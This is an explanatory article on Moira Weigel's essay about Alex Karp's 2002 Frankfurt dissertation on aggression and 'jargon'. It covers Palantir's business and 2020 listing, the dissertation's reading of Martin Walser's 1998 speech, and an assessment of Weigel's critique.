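# Moira Weigel's essay "Palantir Goes to the Frankfurt School"

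## What is the essay, and what was Palantir when it appeared?

"Palantir Goes to the Frankfurt School" is an essay by the media scholar Moira Weigel about the doctoral dissertation of Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir Technologies. Weigel published it on 10 July 2020 in *boundary 2 online*, the web journal of the literary and cultural theory journal *boundary 2*, for a special issue on "The New Extremism". The issue's editors, Adrienne Massanari and David Golumbia, and the journal's editorial board peer-reviewed it. Karp had submitted the dissertation, a study in German of how aggression helps bind people to a society, at Goethe University in Frankfurt in 2002. People had speculated about the dissertation for years because of Karp's later career, but according to Weigel no journalist or scholar had yet analysed it.

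Weigel was then a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows and an editor of *Logic*, a technology magazine she had co-founded. She had trained in comparative literature and film, and most of the essay's translations from German are her own. She has been an assistant professor of comparative literature at Harvard since autumn 2024, after teaching at Northeastern University, according to metaLAB's *Moira Weigel*. Her Harvard University faculty page, *Moira Weigel*, lists her as on leave for 2026–27.

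Karp, an American, took his first degree at Haverford College in the late 1980s and went on to Stanford Law School before Frankfurt, according to KWI Blog's *Alex Karp Palantir und „Dual Use in the Humanities* (2026). He did not pursue an academic career but founded Palantir with Peter Thiel, his former roommate, and others, and became its chief executive. Thiel, a technology investor, was one of Donald Trump's most visible supporters in the 2016 election.

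### What Palantir sells

Palantir makes software that joins up records an organisation already holds in separate places. Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), filed before its shares began trading, explains the method. The software first connects to the customer's existing systems, which might be personnel files, maps, sensor logs or spreadsheets. The customer then defines what the records are about in terms of objects (such as people or events), their properties, and the relationships between them. The company gives the example of a car maker's airbag, which appears in a parts database as a serial number. Once the software has linked that number to a supplier, a version of the part and every other vehicle with the same airbag, a safety engineer can decide whether to recommend a recall. For a defence agency, the objects are personnel, equipment and missions. Users can search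 the linked records without writing code, or view them as pictures, which Chapman (2020), in *Palantir shares are up big on first day of trading*, compares to spiderwebs. The software also keeps track of where each item came from and who may see it.

In 2020 Palantir had two main products, Gotham and Foundry. It built Gotham, the older one, for intelligence analysts and soldiers, who use it to find patterns in material ranging from intercepted signals to informants' reports. Foundry applies the same approach to businesses' data, though some government agencies use it too.

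Palantir stresses that it does not collect, mine or sell data itself, but its customers can collect a great deal. The company built a case-management system for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants. According to *The War Against Immigrants* (2019), a report by Mijente, a Latino campaign group that opposes Palantir's immigration work, the system provides for the collection of social media activity, telephone monitoring and commercial licence-plate data. ICE used it in a 2017 operation against the relatives and other sponsors of children who had crossed the border alone, and arrested 443 people in 90 days. Work of this kind had drawn protests against Palantir, and objections from some of its own employees, well before Weigel wrote about it.

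### The Frankfurt School and the essay's puzzle

The Frankfurt School is a group of thinkers around the Institute for Social Research, which opened in Frankfurt in 1923. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno were its leading figures before and after the Second World War, which they spent in exile in the United States. Jürgen Habermas became the best-known member of the next generation. These thinkers took from Marx the view that capitalist societies rest on domination, and they wanted to know why people put up with it. They looked for the answer in culture and Freud's psychology at least as much as in wages and factories, which is roughly what people mean when they call them "neo-Marxist".

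Their kind of social theory is called critical theory. In a 1937 essay, Horkheimer distinguished it from traditional theory, which describes how society works and leaves it to others to decide what to do with the description. A critical theory studies domination in order to help people overcome it, so it fails at its own task if it leaves its readers as resigned as before. Weigel relies on this distinction when she argues that Karp kept some of the school's concepts but abandoned their purpose.

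Weigel approaches the question of why the head of a surveillance and defence contractor would have studied this tradition through Silicon Valley's politics. For decades most writers thought of the Valley as liberal or libertarian. In the 1990s two British media theorists, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, gave its outlook a lasting name, the "Californian Ideology", a mixture of the hippies' love of personal freedom and the entrepreneur's faith in markets, with a dislike of the state that suited both. Weigel accepts that many technology executives still think this way, and that the Valley has long supported Democrats. But after 2016 a rival camp became more visible. Engineers from Google and Facebook publicly attacked the liberal culture of their workplaces, and a network of investors and politicians, with Thiel prominent among them, was challenging the Valley's social liberalism.

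That camp often treats the Frankfurt School as a villain. Since the early 1990s, right-wing think tanks in Germany and the United States have promoted a conspiracy theory about "cultural Marxism". According to this theory, Marxists who had failed to bring about an economic revolution after the First World War set out to bring down Western civilisation by infiltrating universities, the media and government, using cultural criticism and political correctness as weapons. Horkheimer, Adorno and their colleague Herbert Marcuse are usually named among the plotters. Weigel points out that the phrase echoes a Nazi one, "cultural Bolshevism". In 2017 the engineer James Damore included a version of the theory in the endnotes of an internal memo at Google, and he lost his job over the memo.

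Thiel had been complaining about political correctness since around his student years at Stanford. Karp, his partner at Palantir, called himself a socialist and a neo-Marxist and, by one journalist's account, regularly talked to his employees about Marxian thought. Karp had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016 and said he would vote for any Democrat against Trump in 2020. But the two men sounded much alike when defending Palantir's contracts. In January 2019 Karp described technology companies that refuse to work with the US government as "borderline craven". That July Thiel called Google "seemingly treasonous" for doing business with China.

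Weigel treats Karp's Marxist label as a clue to what he believes, rather than resolving the puzzle by calling his Marxism a pose or saying that business partners need not agree about politics. She looks for the label's content in his dissertation, where she finds a version of critical theory from which Marx has almost disappeared. She argues that such a theory could be quite compatible with the nationalism Karp and Thiel used to defend the company.

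### Going public

Weigel's essay came out on Friday 10 July 2020, the same week that Palantir took its first formal step towards the stock market. On Monday 6 July, Palantir announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The announcement was a few sentences long and contained no figures. The essay does not discuss the listing, and Weigel could not have used the public version of the registration statement, the S-1, because Palantir did not file it until 25 August.

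The S-1 opens with a letter from Karp. He concedes that software that helps a state watch its adversaries, or soldiers carry out attacks, raises hard ethical questions, but his concern is who should answer them. Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about building software, he writes, but they have no special insight into "how society should be organized or what justice requires". He contrasts Palantir with consumer internet companies, for which people's thoughts and browsing habits are "the product for sale", and complains that work for defence and intelligence agencies has become controversial while businesses built on advertising are commonplace. Palantir, he says, shares "fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values and commitments". The company had meanwhile put some physical distance between itself and the Valley, issuing the July announcement from Palo Alto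 but giving its head office as Denver in the S-1.

Journalists read the letter as a political statement. Shen (2020), in *Palantir's filing to go public invokes patriotism and attacks Silicon Valley*, noted its patriotism and its echoes of political texts. The Los Angeles Times' *Palantir files for IPO with manifesto against Silicon Valley surveillance* (2020) compared it with Thiel's earlier attacks on Google. The letter, which appeared six weeks after Weigel's essay, fits her description of how Thiel and Karp talked about their contracts. It is weaker support for her account of where that talk came from, because a prospectus presents a company to investors, and a firm that sells to armies has commercial reasons to praise loyalty to the state. The letter also does more than repeat Thiel. Karp's main argument is that a few engineers should not settle moral questions for everyone else, a position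 that many people on the left would share.

The S-1 also described a plan for Karp, Thiel and a third founder, Stephen Cohen, to place a special class of shares in a trust. As long as they and their affiliates together kept a minimum holding, the trust would let them control up to 49.999999% of the votes, however many ordinary shares other people bought. Karp and Thiel were planning to run the company together for the foreseeable future, despite their differences over Trump.

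Palantir went public through a direct listing, in which existing holders, such as employees and early investors, sell their own shares and the company receives none of the proceeds. In a conventional initial public offering, the company usually sells new shares to raise money, and banks assess demand and help set the price beforehand. NYSE's *Opening and Trading Direct Listings* (2020) explains how the New York Stock Exchange finds a first price without the banks. The exchange consults the company's financial adviser and publishes a reference price, which is only a guide for investors and not a price at which anyone trades. Buyers and sellers send in their orders, and a market maker on the trading floor uses them to work out the opening price.

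On 22 September Palantir (2020) announced that its registration statement had taken effect. A week later the New York Stock Exchange set the reference price at $7.25, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Direct Listing Reference Price Set at $7.25 by NYSE* (2020). The shares began trading on 30 September at $10 and closed that day at $9.50, according to CNN's *Palantir, the controversial data company, makes its Wall Street debut* (2020). At the reference price, the company would have been worth nearly $16 billion, less than private investors' $20 billion valuation.

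### Contract value and revenue

Weigel relies on one business figure, which can be checked against the S-1. To show that Thiel's support for Trump matched Palantir's interests, she cites Mijente's report for the claim that the company's contracts with the US government had increased by over a billion dollars a year since Trump took office in 2017. This increase cannot be revenue, because Palantir's revenue from all customers in 2019 was $742.6 million. Governments, including foreign ones, accounted for $345.5 million of that, up $90.4 million from 2018. The company had a net loss of $579.6 million in 2019, about the same as the year before, and had lost money every year since it was founded.

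The "potential" value of a government contract is roughly the most the customer could pay over the contract's whole life, including optional extensions it may never take up, while revenue is what the supplier earns in a given period. The largest item in Mijente's table is an Army contract with a potential value of $876 million, which runs from March 2018 to March 2028. If the Army spent the full amount evenly over the ten years, Palantir would earn about $88 million a year.

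Palantir might well earn less. It warns investors that most of its government customers can end their contracts "for convenience", meaning even if the company has done nothing wrong, and that federal agencies cannot commit to an optional extension more than a year ahead. It put the remaining value of its government contracts at $1.2 billion in June 2020, up from $670.6 million at the end of 2018. The $1.2 billion excludes another $2.6 billion in contracts whose funding was still undecided.

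Even as a measure of contract value, Weigel's figure looks too high. Mijente counted at least 29 active federal contracts worth $1.5 billion altogether, and Axios' *Report blasts Palantir for ICE work, Trump ties* (2019) also reported that sum as a total. The contracts in Mijente's table that began after Trump's inauguration add up to about $1.1 billion, most of it from the Army contract. The total therefore rose by over a billion dollars, but over around two and a half years. Someone probably mistook a total for a yearly rate.

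The broader observation that Palantir's government business grew quickly under Trump is correct. Revenue from governments rose by 35% in 2019. In the first half of 2020 it was 76% higher than a year earlier, mainly because of American customers, and it overtook revenue from companies. (CNN gives the government share for 2019 as 53%, but the S-1's figures make it 47% for that year and 54% for the first half of 2020.) It is harder to say how much of the growth Palantir owed to Thiel's politics. Mijente emphasises his influence over appointments in the new administration. Palantir gives much of the credit to a lawsuit it brought in 2016, before Trump was president, over the way the Army buys software.

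## What does Karp's dissertation argue?

Karp's dissertation, *Aggression in der Lebenswelt* (2002), is about why people find relief in saying things that do not make sense. Karp starts from the observation that some statements ease the pressure of a speaker's drives because they are openly irrational. A drive, in Freud's psychology, is an unconscious pressure to act, such as the sexual drive or the disputed drive to destroy. A statement that contradicts its own message lets someone profess loyalty to a culture's rules while voicing a wish that those rules forbid. Nobody punishes the speaker, because the speaker has formally broken no rule. Such statements even help social integration, the processes by which individuals come to feel bound to a society and follow its norms, because they make the burdens of belonging easier to bear. Karp calls these statements jargon, a word he borrows from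 Adorno.

The "life-world" of the title is the shared background of everyday meanings that members of a culture take for granted. According to the subtitle, the dissertation extends the concept of aggression in the work of the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Karp needs both Parsons and Adorno because Parsons can explain how a complicated society holds together but leaves little room for destructive wishes, while Adorno sees such wishes everywhere but never sets out how a culture coheres.

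Karp had trouble finding an example. He first wrote a long essay on *Martha*, a film by Rainer Werner Fassbinder about a woman who marries a sadist. He was interested in the words and gestures that oblige Martha and the people around her to accept her husband's cruelty in silence, but the cruelty kept distracting from them. He also considered using a patient's psychoanalysis, but gave that up because an analyst treats cultural acts mainly as clues to one personality. In October 1998, the novelist Martin Walser gave a speech in Frankfurt attacking public remembrance of the Holocaust, and Karp found his example in the months of argument that followed.

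The thesis is only 129 pages long. The newsletter Unpopular Front links to a full English translation without naming the translator.

### Habermas, Brede and the Freud Institute

The title page of Karp's dissertation lists Karola Brede as first examiner and Hans-Joachim Busch as second, and KWI Blog identifies Brede as the supervisor. Press profiles have often named Jürgen Habermas as the supervisor instead.

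The legend has some basis, because Karp did go to Frankfurt to study with Habermas. In his memoir *My Time with Jürgen Habermas, Europe's 'Last Intellectual'* (2026), he recalls writing to Habermas during his last semester of law school, asking to study with him. He arrived in the summer of 1992, aged 24 and hoping to become an academic. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that attributes the memoir to Politico, describes Karp as a former student who worked under Habermas for much of the 1990s.

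But Habermas refused to supervise the doctorate. KWI Blog cites an essay that Karp published in *Die Welt* on 31 March 2026, shortly after Habermas's death, and reports that the refusal hurt Karp deeply. Unpopular Front says instead that Habermas was the supervisor until the two men had some sort of disagreement and Brede took over. Karp's account deserves more weight because he was there and, since his reputation benefits from the connection to Habermas, he has little reason to invent a rejection. Habermas still influenced the thesis, since Karp takes his working notion of the life-world largely from Habermas's *Theory of Communicative Action*.

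The interest in aggression came through Brede, who taught sociology at the university and had belonged since 1967 to the Sigmund Freud Institute, a centre for psychoanalytic research in Frankfurt. Freud never settled whether human beings have an innate drive towards death and destruction, and the question became political in West Germany after the Nazi period. Such a drive would help explain how ordinary people could commit mass murder, but it might also make their crimes look natural. Others blamed authoritarian upbringing instead. Alexander Mitscherlich, the institute's first director, looked for compromises between the two positions, while his colleague Klaus Horn thought the choice between biology and culture was a false one because each constantly shapes the other.

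Brede began her career during this dispute. By the 1990s she was writing about antisemitism and Germany's relation to its past, and she criticised Habermas for underrating unconscious aggression as a social force. In 1997 she and Karp published an article on Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, a bestseller about ordinary Germans' part in the Holocaust. Karp's dissertation continues her effort to bring Freud's theory of drives back into sociology.

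### Parsons and the watering-down of aggression

Karp sorts social theorists into two traditions. In the one he calls negative, which runs from Hobbes through Nietzsche to parts of Horkheimer and Adorno, social order rests on self-interest and coercion. In the positive tradition, people follow norms because they have internalized them. He places Freud, Émile Durkheim, Max Weber and even Marx in the positive tradition, and chooses Parsons to represent it because Parsons is so consistent that a reader can trace each conclusion back to its premises.

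Parsons divides the social world into personality, culture and society, with culture connecting the other two. Durkheim had shown that a society's moral norms constrain its members. Freud had described how a child internalizes such norms as the superego, the part of the mind that judges. Parsons combines and extends these ideas, arguing that the child absorbs the whole common culture, including its ideas of what things are and what people in various roles ought to do. The process begins when a caregiver satisfies some of a baby's bodily needs and frustrates others. The child gradually comes to want the caregiver's love more than the satisfaction itself. To keep that love, it learns a role in the family, and later it learns wider roles outside. By adulthood, the original drives have become motives that other members of the culture can understand.

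Karp illustrates the result with the sale of a cigar. One man hands over money, another hands over a cigar, and any observer can say what has happened. Suppose the seller is a connoisseur who despises his customer as a fop and recommends a bad, overpriced cigar because he privately enjoys humiliating him. The customer doesn't even like smoking and wants to impress his new girlfriend. Neither man would admit his motive, yet the sale goes through because both keep to the roles the situation calls for. The seller's malice comes up only if he has misjudged his customer, who may then smile knowingly and reach for a better cigar, or walk out.

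The example shows how much unspoken hostility an orderly exchange can contain. Karp complains that this hostility hardly matters in Parsons's mature theory. He speaks of a "Verwässerung", or watering-down, of Freud's concept of the drive. Sociologists in the positive tradition tend to reclassify aggression as deviant behaviour that occurs when people cannot live up to their culture's goals or norms. This leaves out the satisfaction people get from hurting others.

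To recover it, Karp returns to a 1947 essay that Parsons wrote before completing his system, probably with Nazi Germany in mind. Parsons traces aggression to childhood. Children feel insecure, or believe that their parents love a brother or sister more. They are not allowed to hate their own family openly, so they repress the feeling. It persists, and they express it indirectly by hating a scapegoat outside the family. Because people do not notice the substitution, their hatred seems to them a reasonable response to something the scapegoat has done, or would do given the chance.

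Parsons's argument is already close to what Karp wants, and Karp says he picked the essay for what it leaves unresolved, but he finds two faults in it. First, Parsons recognises only one original drive, the libidinal one, and treats aggression as a by-product of disappointed love, whereas Freud eventually added a destructive drive. Second, Parsons defines aggression as an illegitimate injury to other members of the same moral order, so he cannot describe a society that has made aggression its norm. Parsons also mentions that hostile impulses can take symbolic form, but he doesn't explain what the symbols mean in a culture, and at this point Karp turns to Adorno.

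### From Adorno's jargon to Karp's

Adorno's *The Jargon of Authenticity* (1964) attacks the vocabulary of German existentialist philosophy, above all Martin Heidegger's, which had spread after the war into theology, adult education, youth groups and the loftier speeches of businessmen and officials. One of his examples is *Auftrag*, which can mean a customer's order or a solemn mission. A firm can use the word harmlessly for an order it has received. It becomes jargon when the speaker's tone implies some higher meaning, so that listeners feel something and accept it regardless of what the sentence says.

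Adorno objects mainly to what such talk conceals, most clearly in the case of homelessness. Some people have nowhere to live because of how a society distributes money and property, which the society could change. Heidegger wrote instead that the real housing need is that mortals must first learn how to dwell. This presents a political problem as a truth about human existence that no law or wage rise could alter. Such language appeals to people because the fear of losing a job or a home is real, but it consoles them without removing the danger.

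Karp thinks Adorno noticed something important about jargon but did not explain it. In Karp's view, jargon as Adorno left it was a "Sammelbecken" (collecting basin) for Adorno's poetry and could not serve as an analytical concept. He therefore asks what jargon does for its speakers, and answers that it does two things. It helps them adapt to pressures they cannot remove. It also gives them more room to act without regard for general norms, and so satisfies needs they can neither sublimate (redirect into something respectable) nor openly act on. Karp describes this mechanism in his opening pages, where a speaker affirms the social order and expresses a forbidden wish at the same time.

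The wish is usually aggressive. People show that they belong by talking in the approved way, much as they once proved their respectability with a character reference, and a circle of insiders needs outsiders. Karp calls aggression the reverse side of the bond that jargon creates. Insiders must not admit this aggression openly, because that would offend the Christian and middle-class morality they claim to uphold. Karp also credits Adorno with a shrewd explanation of why the deception works. People sincerely want real ties to one another, and jargon gives them a feeling of being sheltered (*Geborgenheit*) instead.

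Karp says openly that he builds on the assumptions under which jargon would make sense as a concept, not on Adorno's own statements. He adds that, whether or not this is a permissible reading of Adorno, it has the advantage of giving him a concept of his own. Adorno starts from a human being cut off from genuine exchange with others, which seems to Karp too philosophical for sociology. Karp starts instead from the friction between demands that people have accepted and wishes that remain forbidden. Adorno also paid little attention to what was peculiar to German culture and said little about the people whom jargon shuts out, so Karp brings in two more thinkers to fill these gaps.

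### The stranger and German inwardness

The first is Georg Simmel, whose 1908 essay on the stranger describes someone who comes today and stays tomorrow. In time the others come to know him very well, but as a stranger, and that becomes his role in the society. Because he is both near and far, he can see that its norms are conventions people made, while the locals take them for the natural order. Karp infers that a stranger annoys people less because he is foreign than because he seems to understand how belonging works and can profit from that knowledge. The locals then blame him for unsettling economic changes that he merely responded to sooner than they did.

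Karp uses Simmel to describe the target of the aggression, whom Adorno had left undefined. Simmel describes the world as the stranger experiences it, while Adorno, in Karp's reading, describes it from the viewpoint of those who persecute strangers. Simmel's stranger can shape his role to some extent, but Adorno's has almost no freedom and is surrounded by people panicking about their own survival.

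Karp takes his history from Helmuth Plessner, a German philosopher and sociologist. In *Die verspätete Nation* ("The Belated Nation"), Plessner argued that defeat in 1918, inflation and mass unemployment cannot by themselves explain why Germans embraced Nazism, since other countries have survived defeats. He looked for the rest of the explanation in Lutheranism. Luther taught that the worth of an action depends on the spirit in which someone does it, not on its success. Over the centuries this teaching produced what Plessner called *Weltfrömmigkeit* (roughly "worldly piety"), a devotion to work and family with a strong sense of inner sincerity and some contempt for politics. It shaped Catholics and unbelievers too. Unlike the French and English, Germans were not used to drawing their identity from a political constitution, and parliamentary institutions meant little to them.

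Karp thinks this is no longer true. He writes that German democracy is now well established, and that anyone who wants to be heard must use the language of democracy. He conjectures that people with undemocratic aims will have to display their democratic credentials to achieve them, and that jargon will therefore become more useful. This is the nearest the thesis comes to a prediction, and it explains why he treats a speech before Germany's elected representatives as his model case.

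### The Walser speech

Walser gave the speech in St Paul's Church in Frankfurt when he received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade. He complained that intellectuals and the media confronted Germans with their disgrace every day, and said that Auschwitz must not become a routine threat or a "moral cudgel" (Moralkeule). Most of the audience stood and applauded. Ignatz Bubis, the head of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, did not, and the next day he accused Walser of intellectual arson.

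Karp says that Walser's claim that someone forces him to think constantly about the mass murder is false if taken literally. But he argues that critics who pointed this out, or who asked which intellectuals Walser meant, had missed how the speech worked. Walser was speaking to people who already agreed with him, not trying to persuade anyone, and he was encouraging them to make their official attitude to the past match their private one.

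Walser draws his listeners in largely through his choice of pronouns. He begins in the third person, describing a man who has been chosen for a prize and is expected to give a critical "Sunday speech", the edifying kind usual on such occasions. The man would rather talk about something beautiful, perhaps trees. Walser jokes that talking about trees, which the poet Bertolt Brecht once called almost a crime, no longer is one because so many of them are sick. Then "he" becomes "I". In Karp's reading, "he" swallows his objection to the unwritten rule, while "I" rebels and says what both were thinking. Neither pronoun quite refers to Walser himself, so listeners can identify with either, and by the time he speaks as himself he is already speaking for them. He can then move easily to "we" and "us", meaning all Germans.

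Walser presents this "we" as under attack. He suspects that the people who keep bringing up the disgrace want to hurt "us", and perhaps feel for a moment closer to the victims than to the perpetrators. If so, striking back is only self-defence. Karp observes that the suffering Walser describes has the same role as real social pressure in Adorno's account, because it is used to justify the retaliation that follows. Unlike Adorno's jargon-speaker, who threatened people, Walser presents himself as responding to a threat, which even an enlightened democrat can do with a good conscience.

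Conscience is also what makes the complaint respectable. Walser quotes Hegel, who described conscience as the deepest inner solitude, and concludes that everyone is alone with it. Public acts of remembrance are therefore in danger of becoming mere symbols, with the quality of lip service. Here Karp brings in Plessner. An audience raised on German inwardness takes it as obvious that real morality is private and ritual is hollow, so Walser does not have to argue the point. Christians had long said much the same about Jewish law, that it replaced moral judgement with outward obedience. Karp thinks that Walser revived this old criticism without knowing it. The speech, he writes, is "of course" not antisemitic agitation. (Brede, in her own article on the affair, was harsher and concluded that Walser had sided with antisemites.)

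Karp argues that Bubis takes the stranger's place. In his account, Bubis embodied the memory of the disgrace for listeners who wanted their peace of mind back, and the real dispute was over the standing of the victims in present-day Germany. Bubis's protest therefore could not refute the speech, and instead completed it by giving the audience a troublemaker to send back to his place. Karp sums up the message they took away as "We don't want to see Bubis any more."

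Karp's reading of the speech is sharp, and readers can check his passage on pronouns against it line by line. He has much less evidence for his claims about the audience. He has no letters or interviews showing what the listeners felt, and at the decisive points he writes that he "suspects" or "presumes". His argument is also hard to prove wrong, because he treats factual refutations as beside the point and Bubis's outrage as confirmation. He asks which genuine need Walser had recognised and distorted, and says the answer would explain the applause, but never clearly gives one. Three pages before the end, he concedes that it remains an open question whether Walser's speech was designed to give the audience's aggression an outlet.

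The thesis has no concluding chapter. Karp returns to the combination of the legitimate and the forbidden that made Walser's speech effective, then paraphrases Walser's message that if taboos should fall, they ought never to have existed. The bibliography follows immediately. Weigel had expected a verdict on Walser here and found the tone of these last pages forgiving.

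## Is Weigel right that Karp emptied Adorno's concept of its criticism?

Weigel thinks Karp kept Adorno's term "jargon" but dropped his reason for using it. Adorno criticized jargon because it gives a false answer to real needs. For example, people who might lose their homes need security, and once they stop accepting talk of authentic dwelling as an answer, critical theorists can ask what would actually make them secure. In Weigel's account, Karp asks only which patterns of speech let aggression into social life and how they hold a group together, so he ends up with a technique for describing jargon but no criticism of it.

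She also objects to Karp's explanation of jargon. Adorno tied it to the conditions of life under modern capitalism, while Karp traces it to drives that are supposed to be the same in every age. Weigel says Karp makes the same mistake with violence that Adorno found in Heidegger, who had turned the insecurity of people in one kind of society into a feature of human existence. Because Karp treats aggression as a permanent fact, he offers no criticism of Walser's speech and "can conclude only that it was effective". Karp's supervisor, Karola Brede, studied the same speech with similar methods and concluded that Walser had sided with antisemites.

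### Truth and effect

Karp anticipated Weigel's objection by 18 years, in a passage she does not quote. On the first page of his introduction, he writes that moving Adorno's criticism into a different conceptual framework has obvious advantages, but that giving up Adorno's premises may deprive the criticism of its "kritische Stringenz" (critical rigour). He later raises a similar worry about the philosopher Axel Honneth, a younger member of the Frankfurt School, who had tried to reconstruct Adorno's theory by listing its premises. Karp wonders whether this robs Adorno's texts of their spirit, and he quotes the lines in Goethe's *Faust* about scholars who drive the spirit out of a living thing and are left holding the parts. One could ask the same about Karp, who rebuilds jargon as a concept that a follower of Parsons could use.

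Several passages support Weigel. Karp is impatient with critics who merely refuted Walser, for example, and in a footnote on Parsons he says he will address the problem of judging social action by norms only at the margins of his discussion.

But Karp does not set truth aside altogether. In the introduction, he says that he will no longer test Walser's arguments *only* for their truth, but will also ask how their effect relates to it. He has already called Walser's complaint about forced remembrance "schlichtweg falsch" (simply false), and he adds that Walser's feeling of being pursued by the Holocaust has no basis at all. Karp asks why so many people applauded a complaint that was plainly untrue. He can ask this without approving of the speech, just as a historian can explain why a piece of propaganda worked without approving of it.

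Weigel has a stronger case about needs. Karp understood the purpose of Adorno's criticism. He explains that jargon presents the social origins of people's misery as constants of existence, when people could expose them and demand change. He also writes that jargon hides a need that only a society free of domination could meet. In the Walser chapter, he returns to Adorno's example of homelessness, contrasting pious talk about caring for existence with talk about the economic inequality that leaves some people without shelter.

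Yet Karp does not answer his own question about which real need Walser's speech recognised and distorted, though Adorno's method requires an answer here. He defines the word "need" and moves on. His account of the speech also makes the question harder to answer. He says the pressure Walser complains of is no longer social in the narrow sense but cultural, because it comes from Germany's historical burden. Adorno could say what would relieve the fear of losing a home, but it is much less clear what Walser's listeners lacked, or what anyone would have to change for them to stop wanting such a speech.

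### Drives and German history

Karp's original German also gives some support to the comparison with Heidegger. Karp says that drives have a biological origin and contain something hostile to a society's norms. He defines aggression as the wish to harm other people's interests for one's own satisfaction, and he does not limit the definition to any period or economic system.

However, he rejects the conclusion Weigel draws. He writes in the introduction that the frictions that move people to act cannot be derived from any existential condition. They come from the clash between accepted demands and forbidden wishes, both of which have a cultural meaning. A drive may be biological, but the culture determines whom its members may hate and how they may express that hatred.

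Karp accuses Adorno of the same fault that Weigel finds in Karp. He says that Adorno treats the aggressive drive as simply given. Near the end he warns that anyone who starts from the corruption of human needs in general has replaced cultural action with an "ontological" concept of need, meaning one based on what human beings are by nature. He says he translated Adorno's descriptions into his own terms partly to avoid this. The accusation is not quite fair to Adorno, and Karp is inconsistent about it, since he says at the start of the same chapter that needs in Adorno are social. But Karp was trying to remove Heidegger's error from Adorno, so it is hard to argue that he fell into it without noticing.

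The most serious gap in Weigel's case is that she never mentions Helmuth Plessner. Karp complains that Adorno neglected the particular culture in which jargon has its meaning, and he spends about a dozen pages using Plessner's history of German Lutheranism to make up for it. Weigel reports a related complaint, that Adorno never explained how an illusion of authenticity became part of the life-world, and says Karp turned to Freud and Simmel for help. Her readers therefore see the parts of Karp's theory that could apply almost anywhere, such as the hatred of strangers, but not the part about Germany.

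Weigel accuses Karp of treating jargon as something outside history. But Plessner traces the inwardness that Walser appealed to back to Luther, and holds that countries shaped by Calvin or the French Enlightenment developed differently. A habit of mind that Germany acquired and its neighbours did not can hardly be a constant of human nature. Karp also thinks that jargon has had to change since Plessner's time because Germans' relation to democracy has changed.

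Karp's use of Plessner does not restore everything he removed from Adorno's concept. Plessner's history is mainly about religion and attitudes to the state, with little about ownership, so Weigel is right that Marx has almost vanished from Karp's version of critical theory. She goes too far in saying that Karp makes violence "the substance of the social". Karp chose Parsons because he thought that shared norms, not force, hold modern societies together, and he criticises the tradition of Hobbes for oversimplifying social life. He wants to find a place for aggression within this shared order. Weigel also says that Karp gives jargon a role in forming all social groups, but his stated claim is more modest. He begins with the observation that *some* statements relieve people's drives, and asks what part jargon plays in modern societies.

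### Brede's verdict and Karp's

Weigel's best evidence that Karp avoided judging Walser is that Karp's supervisor, Brede, did judge him. Brede (2000), in *Die Walser-Bubis-Debatte*, grew out of two lectures at Harvard in early 1999. According to Weigel, Brede asked why the audience had welcomed the speech so warmly, and whether Walser had sided with antisemites even though he avoided openly antisemitic language. She found that he offered his listeners a "relieving rhetoric", which freed them from their awkwardness about discussing Auschwitz in public and left them feeling rather pleased with themselves. She too called this jargon in Adorno's sense. She concluded that Walser had sided with antisemites, because he invited his audience to identify with a "we Germans" that excluded German Jews. He had also left out the victims' point of view by organising the speech around perpetrators and the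 critics who shamed them.

Brede and Karp knew each other's work on Walser's speech. In a footnote Brede recommended an unpublished paper by Karp, probably a draft from the dissertation, and Karp lists her article in his bibliography. His findings are closer to hers than Weigel's contrast suggests. At the end of the Plessner chapter, Karp presents Walser as a model case of bringing antidemocratic traditions into a democratic discussion. Karp says that Walser used democratic language while excluding a particular group, or selected individuals, from the rights that democracy provides. This is very nearly Brede's point about "we Germans". Karp does not name the group here, but in the next chapter he makes Ignatz Bubis his example of the troublemakers whom Walser's listeners could now put back in their place.

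Karp makes other judgements in the Walser chapter. He writes that Walser's moral standard replaces justice with the feeling of being sheltered. He connects hostility towards the stranger who disturbs this feeling with an attitude that Plessner regarded as a precondition of German fascism. He calls Walser's treatment of Germany's historical burden misleading, and says that Walser uses classic criticisms of Judaism against the people who keep the memory of the Holocaust alive. These passages contradict Weigel's claim that Karp refrains from making any normative assessment.

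Karp does draw back from the word Brede was willing to use. He denies that the speech is antisemitic agitation, says that the "I" who speaks in it is no antisemite, and suspects that Walser felt only a vague dislike without knowing what his words evoked. Weigel takes such remarks as signs of a forgiving tone, but some of them may be ironic. Right after denying that the speech is agitation, Karp calls it an appeal to conscience, asks what the appeal is against, and takes up a joke by the French writer Bernard-Henri Lévy, who had compared Walser to Luther. Earlier in the chapter, he mimics Walser's complaint with open sarcasm, writing that not even a meal in the country is sacred, since Auschwitz lurks there too.

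Even if Karp meant every word literally, Walser's ignorance would excuse his intentions but not his actions. Brede saw this, and her verdict, as Weigel reports it, did not depend on what Walser said he felt. Karp had most of the same premises and could have reached a similar conclusion about the speech, so it is fair to criticize him for not doing so. But Karp's chapter concentrates on the speech, while Brede also studied the transcript of a four-hour debate between Walser and Bubis, which the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* hosted two months later, and based part of her argument on how Walser treated Bubis there.

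### The last sentence

Weigel relies heavily on how the dissertation ends. In her version, Walser let his listeners express their forbidden wish to be done with remembrance and so "convinced them" that the taboos should never have existed. If Karp had written that, the dissertation would end by reporting that Walser succeeded.

The German means something different. Karp writes that if taboos should fall in the process, then they ought never even to have arisen, and in the middle of the sentence he puts the words "will Martin Walser uns sagen" (Martin Walser wants to tell us). He is paraphrasing Walser's message and does not say that anyone believed it. Weigel could cite the previous paragraph, where Karp does say that Walser's claims were effective because they combined the culturally legitimate with the forbidden, and that most people felt them to be self-evident. Her account of Karp's interest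 in effect therefore holds, but she cannot use the last sentence to prove it.

Her neglect of Plessner also changes how Karp's ending sounds. In the final paragraph, Karp says that anyone can follow Walser's criticism by the norms of Plessner's *Weltfrömmigkeit*, or worldly piety. Nine pages earlier, he reminds readers that Plessner linked this attitude to fascism. A reader who remembers this is unlikely to find the paragraph forgiving.

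Weigel says the abrupt ending of Karp's dissertation is difficult to interpret, and suggests that the dull explanations may be the most plausible. Karp was writing in a foreign language, and he may have finished in a hurry, as many graduate students do. She notes that his dissertation was 129 pages long, while two others submitted to the same department that year were 314 and 267 pages.

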